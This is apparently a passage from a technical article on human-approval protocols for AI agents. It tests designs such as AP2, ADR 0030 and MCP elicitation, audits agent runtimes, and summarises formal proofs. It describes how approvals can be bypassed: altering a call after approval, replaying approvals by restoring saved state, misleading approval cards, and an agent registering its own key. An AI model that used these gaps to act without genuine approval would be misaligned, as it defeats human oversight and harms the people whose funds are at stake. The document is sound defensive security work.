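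A payment would pose the same problem. For invoice 1187, a classifier of this kind would receive the manager's request and the proposed call, but not the invoice or the email from which the agent took the account number, so it could not check whether the number was right. A fixed rule that compared the account with the company's supplier record would catch a wrong number, provided the record was correct. The manager would then need to see a card only when the account was new or the amount was unusual.

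## Testing an approval protocol

An approval system can work well every day without guaranteeing that only approved actions run. If the manager approves $420 for invoice 1187 and the agent pays $420, the result doesn't show whether the executor would have refused to pay $4,200. To find out, a tester has to change the call after the approval and see what runs.

Wang searched the public tasks of four common agent benchmarks, and none tests whether an approval is bound to the call that runs. AgentDojo and AgentHarm have no human approval step. ToolEmu and InjecAgent include an instruction for the agent to ask the user before risky calls, and ToolEmu scores whether it asked, but neither checks that the call that runs is the one the user confirmed. A good score on any of the four is therefore not evidence about binding.

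Kodathala and colleagues define what an approval protocol should achieve. Suppose an attacker controls everything the agent can reach, including its memory, tools, chats, host computer and stored credentials, while the person is honest. The protocol is secure if

Pr[an action runs that the person did not approve] ≈ 0

where the approval may also be a standing permission that covers the action. The researchers break this goal into seven properties. The failures of web defenses suggest two more, which are the last two in the table.

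### Nine properties and their tests

| Property | Precedent | Test | Passing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from the agent | Multi-factor login; on the web, the same-origin policy, which hides tokens from foreign pages | Try to produce an approval using everything the agent can reach | The executor accepts none |
| Binding to the effect | Payment codes tied to an amount and payee; a web token covers only the session | Approve $420, then change each argument in turn | No changed call runs |
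| Single use with expiry | One-time login codes; web tokens issued for each request | Use an approval twice in a row, twice at once, after restoring earlier state, and after its deadline | At most one payment, and none after the deadline |
| Trusted display | Payment devices that show the transaction; web defenses against clickjacking | Compare the cards for calls that differ in one detail | Different calls give different cards, and the agent's text stays in its labeled box |
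| A record others can verify | Signed payment records; no CSRF equivalent | Give an outsider the person's public key, the record and an altered copy | The outsider can verify the record and detect the alteration |
| Bounded permissions | Payment mandates with limits; SameSite rules on where a cookie travels | Change each fixed argument and exceed each limit | A new card each time |
| Resistance to flooding | Limits on login prompts; no CSRF equivalent | Send many requests in one session and across several | Open cards stay within a limit, and repeated refusals stop new ones |
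| Every route is checked | Web forms and GET requests that skipped the token check | Without an approval, try every tool, page and script that can make the payment | No payment |
| A missing check means refusal | Referer checks that accepted requests without the header | Remove the approval, digest, policy and log one at a time | No payment |

Binding comes mainly from payment authorization, because a synchronizer token isn't tied to the amount. The signed record also comes from payment authorization. Independence, expiring codes and the concern about flooding come from multi-factor login, where an attacker who can trigger prompts at will may eventually get one accepted. Only the last two properties come mainly from CSRF, although web defenses have partial versions of several others.

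Agent software has already failed in both of these ways. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record for agent software used with the TYPO3 content management system, describes two defects in the software's approval code. One interface used a digest to check that the person had reviewed the current version of a request, but a second interface, the Tool Playground, did not supply the digest. The software also logged a warning and continued if it failed to save the record of an approval, so a destructive call could run with no record of who had approved it.

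### Making the tests informative

An executor that refuses everything would pass most of these tests, so each one needs a control in which the tester approves the $420 payment, changes nothing, and confirms that the payment goes through. The tester should also look for the payment in the bank's ledger, because the agent's report may be wrong.

Testing whether an approval is bound to an action requires changing more than the action's arguments. An approval to run a deployment script can still name the same script after someone edits a file that the script reads. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) found that in 296 of 542 commits to software projects (55 percent), the approved object stayed the same while files it depended on changed. These were ordinary changes, not attacks, so the figure shows how much a narrow approval can miss but not how often harm results.

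A tester should therefore also change what the arguments refer to. For example, between the approval and the payment of invoice 1187, the tester might mark the invoice as paid or change the supplier's account in the company's records. The expected result depends on which facts the approval is supposed to cover, so the designers have to list those facts before testing begins.

### Four published designs

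Four published designs divide this work differently: the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Microsoft's ADR 0030, elicitation in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and OpenID's CIBA combined with the internet standard RFC 9396.

| Design | What the approval binds | Who writes the display | What the integrator has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The merchant's checkout and the payment's payee, amount and instrument | A trusted screen, from content the agent assembles | Budget records, refusal of overlapping purchases, a check that the display matches |
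| ADR 0030 | The whole action, through a digest | The host application | The card, separation from the agent, limits on requests |
| MCP elicitation | Whatever the server chooses to protect | The server writes the message and the client displays it | A digest of the call, single use, refusal when the client cannot ask |
| CIBA with RFC 9396 | The requested details, in a token that any holder can use | The requesting backend supplies the details | Reliable details, protection of the token, a check at the service |

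Kodathala and colleagues tested the first three. Their gateway did best, which is unsurprising because they chose the seven properties and built it to satisfy them. Their results on the other designs are more informative.

### AP2 and its two mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among a shopping agent, a merchant, a payment processor, a credential provider that supplies the card or account, and a trusted surface, which is the screen where the user approves. A language model may not run the trusted surface. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker.

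The merchant first signs a checkout, J, which lists the goods and the price. The user then approves two signed statements called mandates. The checkout mandate shows the merchant what the user agreed to buy. The payment mandate names the payee, the amount and the card or account. Both contain the digest

d = H(J)

so a payment mandate for one checkout does not match another. The merchant must also compare the digest with its latest version of the checkout, which catches a price that changed after the approval.

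A user who will be away approves "open" mandates that set limits, such as a price range, a list of payees or a total budget. The agent later signs the final mandates with its own key, and the merchant and credential provider check them against the limits. A verifier that doesn't recognize a limit must treat it as failed, so a missing check leads to refusal.

AP2's reference code rejected every mismatched payment that Kodathala and colleagues tried. The protocol enforces single use less strictly when the user is away. The specification puts the main duty on the shopping agent, which must not approve a second purchase under the same open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first. Payment providers are allowed, but not required, to reject overlapping purchases. Relying on the agent is odd in a protocol that treats agents as attackers. The documentation suggests that ordinary code should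 guard the agent's signing key, which would help if the agent cannot bypass that code. A tester should send two overlapping purchases and see whether the provider refuses one.

Budgets have a similar gap. The rules require verifiers to add up earlier payments, but the reference code does so only if the integrator saves those payments and supplies the total. Otherwise, two payments that are each below the budget can both pass even though their sum exceeds it.

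The display also needs testing. In one example in AP2's documentation, the agent's request puts the text for the confirmation screen in one object and the mandates in another. The trusted surface has to check that they match, or the user might read one amount and sign another. The sample card that Kodathala and colleagues examined shows the payee's name, which the merchant chooses, while the mandate identifies the payee by an ID. Two payees could therefore look the same on the card.

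The documentation defines the maximum of a price range as a whole number of cents, but its example is 100.50, which one implementer might read as about a dollar and another as about a hundred dollars. Tests with payments just below and just above each limit would expose the disagreement.

### ADR 0030 and its host application

ADR 0030 is a design record for Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, accepted in June 2026. Kodathala and colleagues rate it the strongest of the designs they tested from other groups. Its digest covers the whole action, and each approval works only once. Validation "fails closed", so the executor refuses the call if a required item is missing or wrong. A language model's advice cannot replace a human approval that the policy requires.

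The design leaves the card and the choice of approval device to the host application. It also sets no limit on pending requests, and the module accepted 50 in one test. If an integrator adopted ADR 0030 without adding these parts, approvals would be well bound to actions, but the card might mislead the person approving them.

ADR 0030 specifies a hash-chained log. Each entry contains a digest of the previous one, so a later edit breaks the chain, which helps a company detect changes to its own log. However, the approving manager does not sign the action, so an outsider cannot confirm the approval with the manager's public key.

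### MCP elicitation after the July revision

Elicitation lets an MCP server ask the user a question during a tool call. Developers plan to use it as an approval protocol, although it was not designed as one. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of a new version, the database company Supabase gives the examples of confirming the cost of a new project and confirming a query that would delete data.

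Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires the server to send a human-readable message and leaves the interface to the client. It does not require the message to describe the call accurately. Kodathala and colleagues set up a test server that sent identical messages for two payments to different accounts, one a thousand times larger than the other. Both payments ran after the answer "accept".

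The July 2026 version also changed how an answer reaches the call. Servers used to keep the original call open while they waited. Now the server ends its first reply with a request for input and a block of state. The client collects the answer, then sends the whole call again with the answer and the state attached.

Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* says servers must treat the returned state as attacker-controlled and, if it affects authorization, protect its integrity. It recommends, but does not require, that the protected state include the user, a short expiry time, and an identifier for the call, such as a digest of its "salient parameters". These measures don't guarantee that an approval is used only once, so a server that needs that guarantee has to keep its own record of used approvals.

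A server that follows all of this advice can bind an answer to a payment, provided its developers treat the account number as salient. If they omit the digest and trust the arguments in the second request, an answer about $420 could authorize $4,200. One server can pass the binding test and another fail it even though both comply with the specification, so a buyer learns very little from the claim that a server "supports elicitation".

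*Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) recommends a clean refusal over an unsafe fallback when a destructive operation needs confirmation and the client cannot complete the exchange. A tester can check this by connecting a client that does not support elicitation and requesting a deletion.

In URL mode, which sends the user to an external page, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page, so the server must wait for the result from that page. It must also verify that the person who completes the page is the user whose agent made the request. Otherwise, someone could pass the link to another user and have that user's authorization attached to the wrong account, much as in login CSRF.

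### CIBA with structured details

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets an application ask an identity provider to contact a user on a separate device, such as a phone. Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) lets the application include structured details in its request, such as an amount and a payee. The identity company Auth0 offers this kind of approval for individual agent actions, according to Kodathala and colleagues.

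The user answers on a separate device, a phone, which helps keep the answer independent of the agent. But the application's backend supplies the details, and if the agent can influence that backend, the phone may display a false description. A successful approval also produces a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, rather than the user's signature over the details.

The service that receives the token must therefore compare the payment with the approved details and refuse a second use. Kodathala and colleagues did not test CIBA, so these are consequences of its design, not measured failures. A deployment could pass the binding test if its service compares the payment with the approved details every time.

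### Ten agent runtimes

Many developers use the approval step that comes with their agent runtime rather than choosing among these protocols. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes. They ran nine with a simple program in place of the language model, so that a model's choices would not affect the results, and reviewed the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. They excluded Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor because these are proprietary and the researchers did not run the manual tests they had written for them.

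CrewAI and AutoGen each had two mechanisms, a general way to ask a person for input and a specific approval gate, so the audit has 12 rows. Binding could be tested in eight of them. The audit does not count an approver's legitimate edits to a call as a failure. A runtime fails if anyone who can use its ordinary resume function can change the approved call. It gets a partial result if changing the call requires write access to its stored data, and passes if neither kind of access allows the change.

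| Runtime and version | Binding | Single use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | Pass | Partial |
| AutoGen 0.7.5, approval gate | Pass | Pass |
| MCP Python SDK 2.3.0 | Pass | Not applicable |
| Google ADK 2.12.0 | Partial | Partial |
| LangGraph 1.2.15 | Fail | Partial |
| Agno 3.1.3 | Fail | Partial |
| Pydantic AI 2.56.0 | Fail | Partial |
| CrewAI 1.15.27, approval gate | Fail, low severity | Pass |

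LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and CrewAI all fail because none of them compares the call with a fixed copy of what the person saw. LangGraph and Agno run whatever arguments are in the saved state when the run resumes, while Pydantic AI takes them from a message history that the caller supplies. In CrewAI, later code can change arguments that earlier code approved. The OpenAI runtime makes this comparison and rejects a resumed call whose arguments have changed.

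To test single use, the researchers repeated the same call with the approval, tried the approval on another call, and tried it again after restoring an earlier state. All five partial results come from the last test. The runtime records in the run's state that the approval has been used, so restoring an older copy makes the approval usable again. A separate record of used approvals would prevent this. The two gates that passed request a new approval for every call.

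These results describe each runtime's default approval step, and a team can add the missing checks. The audit leaves independence out of its counts because an approval function that runs in the agent's own process can't be independent. It also leaves out 32 results that depend on interpreting code or documentation, including all those for display and verifiable records, so the counts of passes and failures come from observed behavior.

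Upgrading may not fix a failure. Arun Kumar's *Loopjacking* (2026) reported that Agno versions 2.5.6 to 3.0.9 could run a different call from the approved one. Kodathala and colleagues later found the same problem in 3.0.10 and in 3.1.3, the latest version they tested. Version 3.1.3 stopped a simple repeat of an approved call from running twice, but restoring an earlier state still allowed a second run. The researchers did not contact the maintainers about their findings.

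Whether MCP passes may also depend on the protocol version. The researchers attribute its pass to the server keeping the arguments, citing the November 2025 specification. A server that uses the July 2026 exchange and relies on the arguments in the second request would need to check them against a digest to get the same result. Developers should rerun the binding test after each upgrade, including protocol upgrades.

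### What the formal proofs assume

A tester can try only some sequences of events. Kodathala and colleagues therefore also modeled their gateway in Tamarin, in which the agent chooses every call, sees every signature and can send any message to the gateway. The analysis covers an unlimited number of sessions. Its central claim is that, for every action a and approval identifier id,

Run(a, id) at time t ⇒ Approve(a, id) at some time t′ < t

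In words, if the gateway runs an action under an approval, the person approved that same action for that identifier beforehand.

The researchers wrote 53 lemmas (statements for Tamarin to prove or refute) across seven models. All 53 had the expected result. The researchers included weaker designs that they expected to fail, so these results don't amount to 53 guarantees.

The main results depend on three assumptions: that the person decides from the card's trusted fields, that only the phone's owner can register the first key, and that the approval page shows the card that matches what the phone signs.

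| Conclusion | Reads trusted fields | Owner registers first key | Page is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway ran only what the person approved | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| The phone signed the digest of the action that ran | – | Assumed | – |
| An outsider can verify which digest the phone signed | – | Assumed | – |
| An outsider can conclude that the person approved the action | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
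| A standing permission stayed within its limits | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| One approval led to at most one action | – | – | – |

The researchers then removed each assumption in turn. If the person relies on the agent's explanation or the page is dishonest, the person may mean to approve one action while the phone signs another. An outsider can still verify what the phone signed, but cannot conclude that the person agreed to it.

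Removing the rule about the first key does more damage because the agent can then register its own key, so a valid signature no longer shows that the person's phone was involved. The test of independence should therefore cover key registration and the replacement of lost phones.

The weaker designs show that each property needs its own test, because a design can lack one and still pass the tests for the others. An approval that was not bound to a specific action still worked only once, but it could authorize the wrong action. When the researchers removed the step that marks an approval as used, only the single-use test failed. When they replaced the passkey with a secret key that the gateway also held, only the test of outside verification failed, because the gateway could have created the signature itself.

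The proofs cover a model of the protocol, not the gateway's roughly 5,600 lines of Python, which could contain mistakes. They leave out expiry times and the free text that a standing permission allows to vary. They also assume that two different actions never share a digest. Tests of the running software have to cover these gaps.

### Valid signatures and unintended purchases

According to Kodathala and colleagues, *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv et al., 2026), a security analysis of AP2, argues that valid signatures on the mandates do not guarantee that a purchase reflects the user's intent. They also cite *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), in which Jiang and colleagues used Tamarin and found consistency problems across AP2 and three other protocols. Aviv and colleagues' objection would still apply even if developers fixed all of those consistency problems.

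Suppose the manager lets an agent spend up to $500 on office chairs from two approved shops. A misleading product page leads the agent to buy poor chairs for $490. The signatures are valid and the purchase is within every limit. According to its documentation, AP2 relies on these limits to contain the loss, since an agent may choose badly. Containing the loss is a reasonable goal for a payment protocol, but it doesn't guarantee that the purchase is the one the manager wanted.

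In a dispute, AP2 allows the contents of verified mandates and receipts to serve as evidence of what the user saw. That goes further than the proofs by Kodathala and colleagues support, because a signature shows only what a device signed. The user saw the same content only if the page displayed it faithfully.

AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to sign the mandate without the user's key, after the user has consented on the company's screen, and some deployments work this way. The signature then records the company's statement that the user agreed, so it is weak evidence for the company if the two later disagree about what the screen showed.

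*EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual IETF draft and not an adopted standard, proposes a signed approval receipt that someone outside the company and its agent runtime could check. By their reading, Kodathala and colleagues found no such record in any of the ten runtimes. A receipt would help the manager prove that the phone signed for $420, not $4,200, but it could not show that the manager had read the card or wanted the chairs.

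### When a second device is worth using

In the trials by Kodathala and colleagues, approving actions on a phone was not measurably safer than approving them with a trusted card on the agent's own computer, but none of the simulated attackers could alter that computer's display.

A fairer test would also let the attacker change what the computer shows and press its buttons. The card on the computer would then offer little protection, because the attacker could alter it or approve the payment without the manager.

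Kodathala and colleagues conclude that the extra device is justified when the agent's computer may be compromised or when someone may need to prove the approval later. They have not tested whether people read a card more carefully on a phone.

For the supplier payment, the choice of approval device depends on whether the agent can access the manager's laptop. If the agent works on a remote server without that access, the laptop is already a separate device, and a trusted approval page there may be enough. If the agent can run commands on the laptop, the manager should approve the payment on a phone that the agent cannot control.
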